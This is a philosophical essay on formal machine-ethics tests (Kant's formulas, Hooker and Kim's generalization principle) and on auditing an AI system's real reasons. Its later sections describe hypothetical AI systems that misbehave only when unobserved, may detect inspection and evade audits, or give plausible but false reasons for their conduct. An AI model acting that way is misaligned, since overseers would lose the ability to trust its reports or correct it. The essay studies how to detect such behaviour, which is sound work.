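McDonald argues that the three principles forbid some innocent actions and permit some wrong ones. In his example of an innocent action, two guests at a party both want the last slice of brie, and one reaches the table first and takes it. Taking it frustrates the other guest's plan but isn't wrong.

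Kim and colleagues can answer this in the same way as the street-crossing case. Wanting the brie is only a preference, and a polite guest's plan is to take the slice *if she gets there first*. The guests cannot both get there first, so their plans are consistent.

The kleptomaniac might use this answer too and say that the woman plans to buy a ticket only if she gets to her wallet before a thief does. She would agree that she cannot pay otherwise. But she thinks the money is hers anyway, so she does not think that getting there first justifies spending it. The guest does think that getting to the brie first justifies taking it. The difference between theft and helping oneself therefore depends on other people's real reasons, which reflect ideas about property that the principle does not contain.

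McDonald also objects that the utility principle is too demanding. If he tells his self-driving car to take him to buy brie, he does not want it to reply that he could be doing something more beneficial to society. The 2018 and 2021 papers contain no good answer to this objection, since they require agents to choose the best ethical option and don't allow options that are merely harmless.

His other cases concern people who agree to bad treatment, such as a person who plans to be sold into slavery. Hooker and Kim's requirement of realistic alternatives excludes people who sell themselves because they are starving. Hooker and Kim also say in the AI Magazine article that giving consent must itself be a coherent action plan, but it is unclear whether this rules out voluntary slavery. After the sale, each of the person's plans could include the condition "if my owner allows it", and such plans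 would not conflict with the owner's. A well-informed person with good alternatives might therefore be able to consent to slavery.

In a case McDonald calls Lock, people who buy autonomous cars agree that the doors will stay locked unless the driver is doing whatever most benefits the greatest number. He thinks this policy passes all three principles, although it traps drivers in their cars. Hooker and Kim can reply that accepting terms in a sales contract is often not informed consent. If every manufacturer imposed the same terms, buyers would also lack a realistic alternative. McDonald's assumption that the agreement maximizes utility is doubtful too, since people trapped in cars can't do much good. But if buyers understood the terms, could easily have bought an ordinary car, and the policy really did maximize utility, Hooker and Kim would probably have to accept it.

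In Veer, everyone in a society of autonomous cars agrees that in an unavoidable crash, a car may steer towards pedestrians to save its occupants if there are fewer pedestrians than occupants. Without the agreement, Kim and colleagues could condemn this, because they hold that even failing to brake for a pedestrian violates the pedestrian's autonomy. But they allow people to consent to risks, as when a volunteer accepts that an experimental drug may cause illness. They could still object on behalf of anyone who had not given informed consent, such as a small child.

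Hooker and Kim would have to accept Veer for everyone else if the policy maximized utility. This is less clearly a mistake than McDonald suggests, since a policy that saves more people than it kills could reduce everyone's risk of death. McDonald replies that the agreement does not excuse sacrificing the pedestrians. He needs a principle to support this reply, because Hooker and Kim do not accept moral intuitions as arguments.

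### The Formula of Humanity

McDonald's principle is Kant's Formula of Humanity, which requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. He argues that it rules out Lock, Veer and voluntary slavery, because an agreement does not make it acceptable to treat anyone, including oneself, merely as a means. It also creates a positive duty to further other people's ends, whereas Kim and colleagues' principles only limit what agents may do.

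The formula handles the kleptomaniac well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* describes an account on which we use people when we do something to them for some end and intend their presence or participation to contribute to it. The kleptomaniac needs a woman in a white dress for his amusement, so he uses her. He also gives her no chance to choose whether to take part, so on one interpretation of Kant he treats her merely as a means, however rarely anyone gets such an opportunity.

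That interpretation has its own counterexample. Some lost hikers secretly follow an experienced walker down a mountain because they are too embarrassed to ask for help. They give him no choice about helping them, yet they seem to do nothing wrong. Under one proposed repair, denying someone a choice violates the formula only if they have a *right* to that choice, but then the formula depends on a theory of rights.

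How the formula applies to Veer is less clear. A car that veers to avoid a crash would save its occupants just as well if the pedestrian were not there, so on the encyclopedia's account it does not use the pedestrian at all. McDonald could still make the separate objection that the policy fails to treat the pedestrian as an end.

McDonald doubts that a machine could apply the formula, because recognizing persons and distinguishing a means from a *mere* means requires ethical insight. But when he wrote, Lindner and Bentzen had already described a program for applying it in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018). The program counts people as treated as a means if something that affects them helps bring about one of the action's goals, and as treated as an end if at least one of those goals benefits them and none harms them. It permits an action only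 if everyone treated as a means is also treated as an end.

Lindner and Bentzen also offer a broader reading, on which an action treats everyone it directly affects as a means. The first reading permits diverting a tram to save five people when this will kill one person on another track, because that person's death does not help to save the five. The broader reading forbids it. The two readings would differ on Veer for the same reason.

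The program avoids McDonald's difficulty because a human tells it which beings are persons and whether each outcome is good or bad for them. Olson objects that this makes the verdict depend on "an informal and subjective notion of affect".

The human also lists the action's goals, and this list can be padded as a rationale can. If the kleptomaniac's only goal is amusement, the program forbids the theft, because that goal doesn't benefit the woman. If he adds the goal of teaching her to look after her belongings, the program permits it. It would also permit the theft if he sincerely had that goal.

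## Other logical versions of the test and their treatment of reasons

Adding a goal can make Lindner and Bentzen's program for the Formula of Humanity permit a theft it would otherwise forbid. Programs for the Formula of Universal Law have a similar weakness, because whoever writes the maxim can tailor it to get a particular verdict. Designers disagree about what a maxim should contain, and their choices affect which kinds of tailoring work.

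### Rules with exceptions

A bare consistency check catches few maxims, so Powers suggested in 2005 that adding "buttressing" rules could help it find more contradictions. Kant seems to use such rules himself. McDonald recounts Powers's example of suicide out of self-love. The maxim of ending one's life for one's own good contains no obvious contradiction, but Kant finds one by adding the premise that the purpose of self-love is to further life. Premises like this usually hold but have exceptions. Even Kant might allow someone to die to save the people they love, so a machine would need rules that tolerate exceptions.

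Ordinary deductive logic handles such rules badly because it is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never invalidates a conclusion. In a non-monotonic or "defeasible" logic, new information can defeat an earlier conclusion. For example, a machine with no evidence to the contrary might conclude that a borrower will repay a loan, then withdraw that conclusion when it learns that the borrower is a swindler. Raymond Reiter's default logic, published in 1980, works this way. The survey *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) reports that researchers have considered default logic suitable for representing the conditions that defeat a maxim.

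Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considered three accounts of how Kant's test works:

- **Mere consistency:** the machine deduces actions directly from facts.
- **Commonsense practical reasoning:** the machine also uses defeasible rules.
- **Coherency:** the machine deliberates in a way that resembles belief revision, in which a reasoner adjusts a body of beliefs to fit something new.

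The coherency account might make it harder to invent a reason for a single occasion, because the reason would have to fit with everything else the machine accepts.

In his 2024 paper in Nerode and Liu's proceedings, Hooker argues that his test does not need non-monotonic logic, because exceptions that depend on context belong in the conditions of the plan. Suppose an ambulance operator wants its drivers to use the siren for urgent patients, except when the noise would endanger the patient. The plan then becomes "If the patient is urgent, the siren would help and the noise would not endanger the patient, use the siren." Hooker adds that non-monotonic logic describes a process of reasoning, whereas a test proposition only has to state its outcome.

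This works for exceptions to the agent's own plan, but in Powers's example the premise about self-love is a generalization that Kant uses to evaluate the plan. The verdict on the watch theft depends on a similar generalization, that shops lock up their goods when theft becomes common. Some shops would not, and whoever evaluates the test proposition has to decide whether those exceptions matter. Hooker assigns this evaluation to a separate metasystem, which may still need defeasible reasoning.

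Putting exceptions in the conditions also gives genuine qualifications the same logical form as irrelevant details. The clause about noise and the thief's yellow raincoat are both extra conditions joined by "and", so Hooker needs the maximality rule to tell them apart.

### Circumstances, acts and goals

*Automated Kantian Ethics* describes a system that Lavanya Singh built at Harvard. The system splits a maxim into three parts: the agent's circumstances (C), the act (A) and the goal that the act is meant to achieve (G). Someone short of cash (C), for instance, might falsely promise to repay a loan (A) to get money easily (G). Kim and colleagues include the agent's purpose among the conditions of a plan, but Singh keeps it separate because she follows Korsgaard in testing whether the act would still achieve its goal if everyone adopted the maxim.

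Singh works in dyadic deontic logic, where O{A|B} means that A is obligatory in context B. An obligation can therefore hold in one context but fail to hold in a more specific one. Singh offers this as an answer to Powers's worry about exceptions. The logic allows exceptions to duties, but factual generalizations about trust or theft still need separate treatment.

The system runs in Isabelle, a theorem prover (software that searches for proofs and checks every step). Singh started from an existing Isabelle version of the logic and added the Formula of Universal Law as an axiom, in about 100 lines of code. A tool that searches for counterexamples showed that the axiom did not already follow from the logic and that adding it caused no inconsistency.

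Singh used the system to prove that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible. The results differ because a liar's goal requires somebody to believe the falsehood, while a joker's does not. Singh also assumes that if everyone makes the same false statement, nobody will believe it.

Singh also proved that it is permissible to lie to a murderer who comes to the door looking for a victim. She follows Korsgaard, who points out that such a murderer normally hides his intentions. The householder's maxim is therefore to lie to a liar, and the murderer will believe the lie because he does not know that the householder has seen through him. Korsgaard accepts that this argument does not cover a murderer who announces his plan, and she thinks the householder should then refuse to answer.

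The proofs are valid, but they depend on a definition with an unintended consequence. Singh applies the formula only to "well-formed" maxims, to exclude empty ones such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast." As printed, the definition requires the following for agent s in every possible world:

¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → A(s))

The statement "if C, then A(s)" is false only when C is true and A(s) is false. A well-formed maxim is therefore one whose circumstances always hold and whose act the agent never performs. But Singh defines willing a maxim as performing the act in every world where the circumstances hold, so nobody can will a well-formed maxim. The test supposes that everyone wills it, and in this logic anything follows from an impossible supposition, including that the maxim is ineffective, so every well-formed maxim fails.

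The printed proof about lying confirms this, because it cites neither the definition of a lie nor the assumption about trust. The proof about the murderer also doesn't use its common-sense assumptions, according to a comment in it. The argument that prohibits lying would also prohibit any well-formed joke, which conflicts with Singh's result that joking is permissible.

Singh's eight tests could not reveal the problem because none of them checks that a harmless maxim is permissible. They check, for example, that obligations never contradict each other and that the system can prohibit violent acts as well as broken promises. Her system passed all eight, while a 1976 formalization by Moshe Kroy passed two and the logic without any added axiom passed none.

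Even with a better definition, the verdict would depend on the maxim that a human types in. Singh's example is "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money", which passes because so few people have that name. She says that ruling it out would require an account of which circumstances are morally relevant, and suggests that future systems could use rules of thumb for this or learn to formulate maxims from data. Maximality can handle this case without such an account, because if John Doe would also lie under another name, his name is not part of his plan.

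The same is true of Singh's example of how critics misread maxims. A man wants to marry another man and spend his life with him, and critics state the circumstance in his maxim as "when I am a man". The maxim then seems to fail, because human reproduction would stop if all men acted on it. Kantians reply that the circumstance should be "when I love a man". Singh thinks this correction requires knowing the social fact that people generally marry for love. Hooker and Kim would only need to know that this man would not marry someone he did not love, so being a man is not a sufficient condition for him to marry another man.

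A fact can also be morally relevant without being one of the agent's reasons. Singh imagines a military drone whose maxim is to bomb a factory next to a hospital in order to end a war. The hospital's presence is clearly relevant, but it is not a reason for the bombing. Hooker and Kim would leave it out of the drone's plan unless it affected the decision, and would have to rely on their principles of autonomy and utility to protect the patients.

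### Olson's logic of purposes

Olson, who allows only an action and a purpose in a maxim, joins the two with an operator called For. In the main example, Karli intends to make a false promise to repay Jan, so that she can get money to travel:

For( Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli) )

A few rules determine what follows from such a statement. If Karli acts for a purpose, then she performs the action, she wills the purpose, and the action causes the purpose to come about. If she wills something, she also wills whatever follows from it, and she cannot will its opposite. Anyone who wills something must be alive.

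Another rule turns a maxim into a universal law by replacing names with variables. The law applies to every agent in Karli's position, and to every value of any other name that appears in her purpose. Names that appear only in the action, such as Jan's, become "someone". Karli's maxim produces this law:

∀x ( Wills(x, HasTravelMoney(x)) → ∃y Does(x, falsePromise(y)) )

In words, everyone who wills to have money to travel makes a false promise to someone. A maxim is permissible if and only if no contradiction follows from the agent's willing both the maxim and its universal law, given the facts about the world. The proof against Karli uses three facts:

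- **Fact 1:** Somebody other than Karli also wills to have money to travel.
- **Fact 2:** Promising to repay gets a person travel money only if the lender believes the promise.
- **Fact 3:** Lenders believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

It then runs as follows:

1. Karli wills the universal law. By Fact 1, somebody else in the world she wills makes a false promise.
2. By Fact 3, nobody in that world believes promises to repay. Karli wills this too, because it follows from what she wills.
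3. By Fact 2, a promise to repay gets nobody travel money there. Karli therefore wills that her own false promise will not get her the money.
4. Because she cannot will opposites, she does not will that her false promise will get her the money.
5. But she also wills her maxim, from which it follows that her false promise will get her the money. She therefore does will this.
6. Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other, so the maxim is impermissible.

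The structure resembles Hooker and Kim's formula, which also combines universal adoption with the agent's own reasons and action. However, Olson's facts already produce a contradiction without the universal law. Karli's maxim entails that she makes a false promise. Fact 3 then implies that nobody believes promises to repay, and Fact 2 implies that her promise therefore cannot get her the money. But her maxim also entails that it does.

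Fact 3 causes the problem because it implies that a single false promise destroys all trust. Olson recognizes the general difficulty, citing Powers's point that promising survives occasional defeats, and plans to add quantifiers such as "most" and "few". Fact 3 could then say that lenders stop believing promises when most borrowers lie. Karli's lie alone would leave trust intact, and the test would need the universal law to show that trust breaks down.

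But this repair would make tailoring easier. A contradiction would require many people to share Karli's purpose, rather than just one other person who wants travel money. If she worded her purpose so narrowly that hardly anyone shared it, her maxim would pass. This kind of tailoring is harder under the present proof partly because the proof's assumption about trust is too strong.

### Leaving out circumstances

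Olson's approach and maximality treat narrow details differently:

| Detail in the stated reason | Hooker and Kim, using maximality | Olson |
|---|---|---|
| A circumstance that played no part, such as a thunderstorm | Remove it, if they can discover this | Leave it out |
| A circumstance the agent sincerely relies on, such as a raised drawbridge | Keep it | Leave it out |
| A circumstance that makes the act acceptable, such as a broken traffic light | Keep it | Leave it out |
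| The name of a particular person | Remove it if somebody else would do as well | Replace it with a variable |
| A narrow purpose | Widen it if the agent would also act for other purposes | Depends on the notation |

The main advantage of leaving circumstances out of the maxim is that nobody has to find out whether a circumstance really influenced the agent. Leaving them out also helps with the 400 ambulance depots, whose separate plans maximality cannot combine. All the depots then have the same maxim, to use the siren in order to be on time. The universal law therefore covers all 2,000 trips a day, and the maxim fails because the city would crack down.

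This result has a drawback, because no depot has such a broad plan. The drawbridge depot leaves its sirens off when a level crossing causes the delay. Olson's approach keeps the depot's purpose but ignores part of its reasoning, so it does not test the depot's whole rationale.

The same tailored purpose can pass or fail the test depending on how we write it as a formula. If we write the ambulance driver's purpose of being on time for her boss as OnTimeFor(driver, boss), the boss's name becomes a variable, and the law covers everyone who wants to be on time for anyone, including the day care staff. But if we write it as OnTimeForBoss(driver), there is no separate name to replace, and the law covers only drivers who are late for their bosses.

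Some circumstances also matter for good reasons. It may be acceptable to drive through a red light that has been stuck for ten minutes when the road is clear. If the maxim is only "drive through red lights to get across the junction", it fails, because there would be crashes and blocked roads if everyone adopted it. To approve the exception, we would have to describe the action as "driving through a stuck red light", which makes the circumstance part of the action's description.

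Olson does this too. Olson shows the importance of purposes by comparing Karli stabbing Jan to get a job with Karli operating on Jan, "a willing patient", to save her life. Surgery would still save lives if every surgeon acted this way, so the second maxim passes. But the patient's willingness is a circumstance. An operation can also save the life of a patient who refuses it, so a maxim of operating on unwilling patients to save their lives would pass too, unless the facts included, for example, that people would avoid hospitals for fear of forced surgery.

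### Contradictions in the will

McDonald objects that Hooker and Kim use only part of Kant's test. They check whether a universal practice is conceivable, but not whether a rational agent could will it. McDonald's example is a plan to ignore people in need. A society of egoists might be awful, but it seems possible, so the conceivability check alone doesn't seem to rule out the plan.

Olson formally defines both kinds of failure. In a contradiction in conception, an agent wills both that the action causes its purpose and that it does not, as Karli does with her false promise. In a contradiction in the will, the agent wills both the presence and the absence of something needed for willing anything at all. The first produces a perfect duty, such as never to make false promises for money, and the second produces an imperfect duty, which requires people to do something only sometimes and to some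 extent.

In Olson's example of a contradiction in the will, Karli's maxim is never to help anyone, so that she has time for leisure. The proof assumes that everyone wants leisure and that nobody can live without help from someone else. If everyone who wants leisure helps nobody, then nobody helps Karli, so she wills a world in which she is not alive. But she has to be alive to will anything, including her maxim, so she also wills that she is alive.

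Hooker and Kim's formula can detect this contradiction without a separate test. Suppose an agent's plan is "If I want leisure, help nobody." To pass, the agent must want leisure in a world where everyone has this plan. If nobody can survive there, the agent cannot want anything, so the reason no longer applies and the plan fails. McDonald's charge is therefore too broad, because the formula covers whatever an agent needs in order to have reasons at all.

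But this does not fully answer the objection. Olson defends the claim that everyone needs help by pointing out that infants need carers and sick people need doctors. A healthy adult has already survived infancy, and can rationally believe that she would still be alive and want leisure for some time after everyone stopped helping. Olson's proof leaves this out because the logic does not represent time. Egoists could also pay their doctors. If paid treatment does not count as help, many adults can live without help, and if it does, the proof does not cover people who refuse only unpaid help. Kant's worry was also broader than survival, since people need each other for many of their projects, and Hooker and Kim's formula does not capture that.

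The proof also gives Karli a strange, selfish reason for helping. Olson defines an action as obligatory for a purpose when omitting it for that purpose is impermissible. Because Karli may not refuse all help for the sake of leisure, it follows that she must help somebody *for the sake of leisure*. Olson summarizes this result as a duty to help some people, which leaves out the purpose.

### Where the maxims come from

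Kant's test begins by identifying the maxim, which, as Millgram explains, should capture the agent's own understanding of the action and the reason for it. Singh's and Olson's systems start after that step. Singh says practical use would require an "input parser" to translate real situations into maxims, which is an unsolved problem.

Olson also assumes that somebody has already formulated the maxim, and calls this "a sincere limitation". Karli's murder of Jan can be truthfully described as "destroying a collection of cells", but the logic may permit the act under that description. Olson notes that philosophers think choosing the right description probably still requires moral judgment.

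Related work has the same gap. Hooker cites Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord's 2017 formalization of the doctrine of double effect, under which an agent's intentions also matter. A prover can apply the doctrine to a statement of the agent's intentions, but somebody has to supply a true one. Olson hopes to draw on causal definitions of intention in future work.

Prabhumoye, Boldt and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, show how much the test depends on the reasons ascribed to the agent when the agent is a machine. They apply an informal version of the generalization principle to a question-answering system that answers without being sure of its answer or knowing how it reached it. They ascribe two reasons to the system. It believes that the user does not know the answer and that the user will trust the answer without asking for an explanation. If all such systems behaved this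 way, users would stop trusting them. The action therefore fails the test, because the second reason would then be false.

But nothing in the system has to correspond to either belief. An engineer could equally say that the system gives an answer because that answer has the highest score. Universal adoption would still destroy users' trust, but the answer would still have the highest score. On Prabhumoye and colleagues' version of the test, an action fails only if universal adoption contradicts the reasons for it, so giving the answer would pass under the engineer's account. Their principle cannot determine which account is correct.

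Powers set a standard that would close this gap. In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2011, a reprint of the 2006 article), he writes that a machine that is ethical in itself must have something like practical reasoning that results in action. If a machine acted because a prover had approved its maxim, the tested maxim would help explain what it did. Singh's and Olson's provers do not control any agent this way.

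Karli's maxim, written with Olson's For operator, implies that she makes the promise and wills to have travel money. This implication only spells out what the person who wrote the formula already asserted, so it doesn't connect the maxim to what Karli actually does. If she really wants the money to pay a gambling debt, the formula is false, but the prover will still derive a verdict from it.

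## Whose reasons are tested, and checking them from rules and behaviour

Checking whether a stated reason is true requires knowing whose reason it is. Karli makes her own promises, but when a self-driving ambulance turns on its siren, the reason could belong to the programmer who wrote the rule, the company that approved it or the machine. Hooker and his co-authors have given different answers over the years, and each answer requires different evidence.

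### From the programmer to the machine

In 2018 Hooker and Kim treated the human programmer as the agent. They considered machines autonomous only in the limited sense of following internal rules without constant human control, so they asked which rules a person may ethically put into a machine. Later that year Hooker argued that a machine can be an agent if its own reasons can explain its behaviour. The 2019 AI Magazine article combines these positions by applying ethical principles to the human designer until truly autonomous machines exist. In 2021 Kim and colleagues treated the driver or the software designer as the agent in their driving examples. In his 2024 paper in Nerode and Liu's proceedings, Hooker treats the system as the agent and takes its reasons from its production rules, which are if-then instructions that trigger actions.

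| Version | Whose reasons count | What someone has to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Hooker and Kim, 2018 | The programmer's | Why the programmer put the rule into the machine |
| Hooker, 2018 | The machine's, if it can explain itself | Whether the reasons it gives really explain its behaviour |
| Hooker and Kim, 2019 | The designer's, until machines are autonomous | Why the designer chose the behaviour, or later whether the machine's own reasons are real |
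| Kim and colleagues, 2021 | The driver's or designer's | What that person takes to justify the action |
| Hooker, 2024 | The rule-following system's | Whether the rule gives the most general conditions for the action |

These answers can lead to different verdicts on the same siren rule. Suppose a programmer installs the rule "In a medical emergency, use the siren" but plans to replace it with a broader one once the city has inspected the software. The installed rule passes the generalization test. The programmer's plan fails, because if every programmer switched rules after inspection, the city would start inspecting again later. The rule is therefore acceptable under the 2024 version, but under the 2018 version the programmer acts wrongly by installing it as part of this plan.

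Kim and colleagues point out that more than 100,000 lines of code already regulate an ordinary car. The many people who write and approve a program that large may have different reasons for the same rule. For example, an engineer may want to save patients, while a manager wants to win a contract. The papers refer to "the designer" as if there were only one, and do not explain how to combine the reasons of a team.

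### The household robot

Hooker uses the example of a robot that leaves the dishes unwashed because of rust in its joints to show what he expects from a machine with its own reasons. A mechanic found the rust and told the robot to wait for a rustproof coating. The owner can ask another question after each of the robot's answers.

Hooker doesn't require the robot to explain every movement of its arms. People drive and brush their teeth mostly out of habit, and he counts them as agents as long as they choose when to start. A robot can likewise run a preprogrammed sequence of movements. It also needn't be completely transparent, because people are often hard to understand too. Hooker thinks we must learn to read machines' motives as we read other people's.

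A sensible conversation is weak evidence about motives, though. A robot could avoid the dishes because washing them uses a lot of battery power, and give rust as the reason because owners accept it. The owner can check with the mechanic that the rust exists, but real rust may still not be why the robot avoids the dishes. A better check is to apply the coating and see whether the robot starts washing them. The owner could also ask it to mop the floor, which exposes it to water too. If it mops but still avoids the dishes after the coating, rust probably wasn't its reason.

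One of Hooker's suggestions for building such a machine makes this problem worse. He imagines a neural network that learns to "concoct" reasons for its actions, which engineers would then check against the ethical principles. If the network chooses an action and then finds a reason for it, the tests are applied to a reason that had no part in the choice. The design would work better if the machine had to produce the reason before acting and could not act if the reason failed the tests. Even then, engineers would have to make sure that the machine had not chosen the action first and then found a reason to fit it.

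### Checking a machine that runs on rules

Kim and colleagues conclude that the part of an AI system that makes ethically relevant decisions must be rule-based, because it must consist of action plans. Such a system is easier to check because people can read the rules that produce its behaviour.

The AI Magazine article provides a suitable example. A designer has correctly told a self-driving ambulance to use its siren in emergencies, but has added many narrower instructions for other trips. Each covers one pair of locations and one hour of the day, because the best route varies. With 50 locations and 24 hours, there would be 50 × 49 × 24 = 58,800 such instructions. An inspector who wants to know why the siren came on during one of these trips can proceed in four steps:

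1. **Find the rule that fired.** The ambulance's log points to an instruction to use the siren on route Z if a patient needs nonemergency transport from X to Y between 9 and 10 am and the siren would make the trip faster.
2. **Find the more general plan behind it.** The other instructions also turn on the siren for nonemergency patients whenever it saves time. The locations and hours affect only the route. The general plan is therefore to use the siren, on the best route, whenever a patient needs nonemergency transport and the siren would be faster.
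3. **Form the test proposition.** Let N(a) mean that agent a has a patient who needs nonemergency transport, F(a) that the siren would be faster, and S(a) that a uses the siren on the best route. Substituting these into the generalization formula gives ◇P( ∀x(N(x) ∧ F(x) ⇒ S(x)) ∧ N(a) ∧ F(a) ∧ S(a) ).
4. **Evaluate it offline.** Researchers estimate how motorists would respond if all ambulances followed the plan. Hooker and Kim expect motorists to ignore the sirens, so F(a) would be false and the plan fails.

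Hooker's metasystem does this last step, so the ambulance doesn't have to do it while driving. The designer can then remove all 58,800 instructions.

The second step is easy here because the instructions cover every location and hour, so a program could find the general plan by merging them. But the rules don't always show why the designer wrote them. Suppose the only instruction is "If the pickup is in district 4, 7 or 9 and the siren would save time, use the siren." The designer may have chosen these districts because they have the worst traffic, or because most residents there have private insurance that pays extra for a fast trip. Both reasons are more general than the list of districts, and either would produce the same code.

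To tell them apart, an inspector needs evidence about the designer. Emails and earlier drafts of the code might help. So might seeing whether the designer removes district 7 from the list if a new road ends the traffic jams there but its residents keep their insurance. This is the day care question applied to the designer instead of an ambulance driver.

Hooker could reply that in his 2024 version the system is the agent and the districts are its reasons. But he also assumes that the conditions in a rule are the most general ones under which the system is to act. Whether "district 4, 7 or 9" is the most general condition depends on what the rule is for, and to learn that, the inspector has to go back to the designer.

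### Varying one condition at a time

A trained neural network has no readable rules for an inspector to trace. The inspector can still put the system in a simulator, choose a trip on which it uses the siren, and change one condition and nothing else. If the system then stops using the siren, that condition made a difference.

Consider a self-driving ambulance and three yes-or-no conditions. U means that a patient aboard urgently needs a hospital, L that the ambulance would be late without the siren, and W that the city is watching how ambulances use their sirens. Suppose the system behaves as follows:

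| Case | U: urgent patient | L: late without siren | W: city watching | Siren |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | On |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | On |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Off |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | Off |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Off |
| 6 | No | Yes | No | On |
| 7 | No | No | Yes | Off |
| 8 | No | No | No | Off |

Starting from case 1, an inspector finds that the siren turns off if either the patient (case 5) or the risk of being late (case 3) is removed. Removing the city's monitoring (case 2) makes no difference. The inspector concludes that the system uses the siren when a patient is in urgent need and there is a risk of being late without it, which is a good plan.

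Case 6 shows that the conclusion is wrong. With nobody watching, the ambulance uses its siren to save time even when there is no urgent patient. The full table fits the formula L ∧ (U ∨ ¬W), so the siren comes on if the ambulance would be late and either the patient is urgent or nobody is watching. The inspector missed this because case 6 differs from case 1 in two conditions. If the system can detect that it is being inspected, W may also be true throughout the audit, in which case the audit will never include case 6.

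Starting from case 2 gives a different wrong answer, that only lateness matters. The siren stays on if the patient is removed, because nobody is watching, and it stays on if the monitoring is turned on, because there is a patient.

Testing every combination avoids these mistakes, but the number of combinations doubles with each condition. Three conditions give eight cases, while 20 give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. At one trip per second, a simulator would need about 12 days to test every combination of 20 conditions and almost 35,000 years for 40. With 20 conditions, changing one at a time from a single starting case takes 21 trips, and adding every pair of changes brings the total to 211. Testing pairs would have found case 6, but it could miss misuse that depends on three changes.

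The system may behave differently in any case the inspector skips. After the four trips starting from case 1, four rows of the table are still blank, and they can be filled in 2⁴ = 16 ways. A proof in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses a similar idea. It constructs a causal model that matches all the observed interactions but, wherever the observations leave the outcome open, assigns one option the outcome 0 and its alternative the outcome 1. Two models that match the same observations can therefore differ sharply in what they predict for unobserved situations.

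Even a full table covers only the conditions the inspector thought of. If the siren also depends on the day of the week and every simulated trip takes place on a Monday, the table will look complete but miss that dependence.

### Securing the outcome in advance

The conditions in an action plan include the agent's purpose, which we can investigate more directly by supposing that a desired outcome will happen anyway and asking whether the agent would still act. If a driver would leave the siren off once she knew that a doctor had already treated her patient, she was probably using it to help the patient.

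In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) turn this idea into a definition. They describe the world with a causal model, a set of variables and equations showing how some variables affect others. The agent assigns probabilities to the possible situations and utilities to the results, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

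On the simplest definition, an agent intends an outcome if she would not have acted had the action been unable to affect it. This definition fails when an agent has two purposes and either alone would have led her to act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of Louis, who plants a bomb because he wants two people dead. He would still have planted it if it could have killed only one of them, whichever one that was, so by this definition he intended neither death.

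Their own definition therefore considers sets of outcomes. Write U(a) for the expected utility of action a, and U(b; O←a) for the expected utility of doing b instead while the outcomes in O still turn out as they would have under a. Let R be the set of alternatives to compare with a. The agent intends to affect the outcomes in O by doing a if and only if some set O′ that includes O meets two conditions:

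- **Sufficiency:** U(a) ≤ max U(b; O′←a), taking the best alternative b in R. Once the outcomes in O′ are secure, some alternative is at least as good as a.
- **Minimality:** U(a) > max U(b; O\*←a) for every set O\* that leaves out part of O′. Securing anything less would not be enough.

We can apply this to the driver who has a dying patient aboard and a boss waiting at the hospital. Suppose she gives a value of 5 to getting the patient there in time, 3 to meeting her boss on time and −1 to disturbing other motorists. Without the siren she will be too late for both. Using it is worth 5 + 3 − 1 = 7 to her. The only alternative in R is to leave it off:

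| Outcomes secured in advance | Value of leaving the siren off |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The patient arrives in time | 5 |
| She meets the boss on time | 3 |
| Both | 8 |

Leaving the siren off is at least as good as using it only if both outcomes are secured, so she intends both. She does not intend to disturb the motorists, because securing that outcome as well would not help make the siren unnecessary. If the meeting were worth only 0.5 to her, using the siren would be worth 4.5. Securing the patient's arrival alone would then be enough, since 5 is more than 4.5, and she would intend only that.

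This is an improvement on deleting one reason at a time, which would have ruled out both the patient and the boss as reasons. But the result depends on which alternatives we include. Suppose the driver also knows a back road that would get the patient to the hospital in time without the siren, but would make her late for her boss. Taking it is worth 5. If she could take it and still be sure of meeting her boss on time, it would be worth 8, which is more than 7. Securing the meeting is now enough by itself, so under the definition she intends only to meet her boss. That seems right, because she didn't need the siren to save the patient, but an inspector who didn't know about the back road would reach a conclusion more favourable to her.

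The result also depends on the choice of variables. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, an agent diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it hits a man and stops before reaching five other people. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, the agent intends the collision but not the death. If the model has only a variable for his death, the agent intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention is "very much model dependent".

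The description problem therefore arises again for the generalization test. A model with the variable "she meets her boss on time" can only represent the driver as intending to meet her boss. The plan that fails the test shows up only if someone thinks to include a broader variable, such as "she is on time for something important".

Causal definitions also cover only part of a rationale. The driver's conditions for using the siren include being able to get away with it, but that is a circumstance she relies on, not an outcome she tries to bring about. An inspector can find her purposes by securing outcomes, but has to vary the circumstances separately to find her conditions.

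### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition requires the agent's utilities, which nobody can look up for a trained system. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give a version that needs only behaviour. They guarantee an outcome and check whether the system then acts differently. If it does, and guaranteeing anything less would not have changed its behaviour, the system counts as having intended that outcome.

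Ward and colleagues also correct a flaw in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, which defines the particular result an agent intends as the best one it considers possible. Ward and colleagues imagine an app that recommends videos and scores points while the user watches. The best result for the app is that the user falls asleep with it running, so the earlier definition implies that the app intends this, although it can do nothing to make anyone fall asleep. In Ward and colleagues' version, an agent can intend only outcomes that it believes its choices can affect.

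They apply the behavioural test to agents that other researchers trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers then put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Agents that had trained with coins in many places changed course, so by this test they intended to get the coin. The two kinds of agent would behave the same on any level with the coin at the end.

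Ward and colleagues also tested the language model GPT-4. A user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call the emergency services and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Under the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended to get an ambulance to the user.

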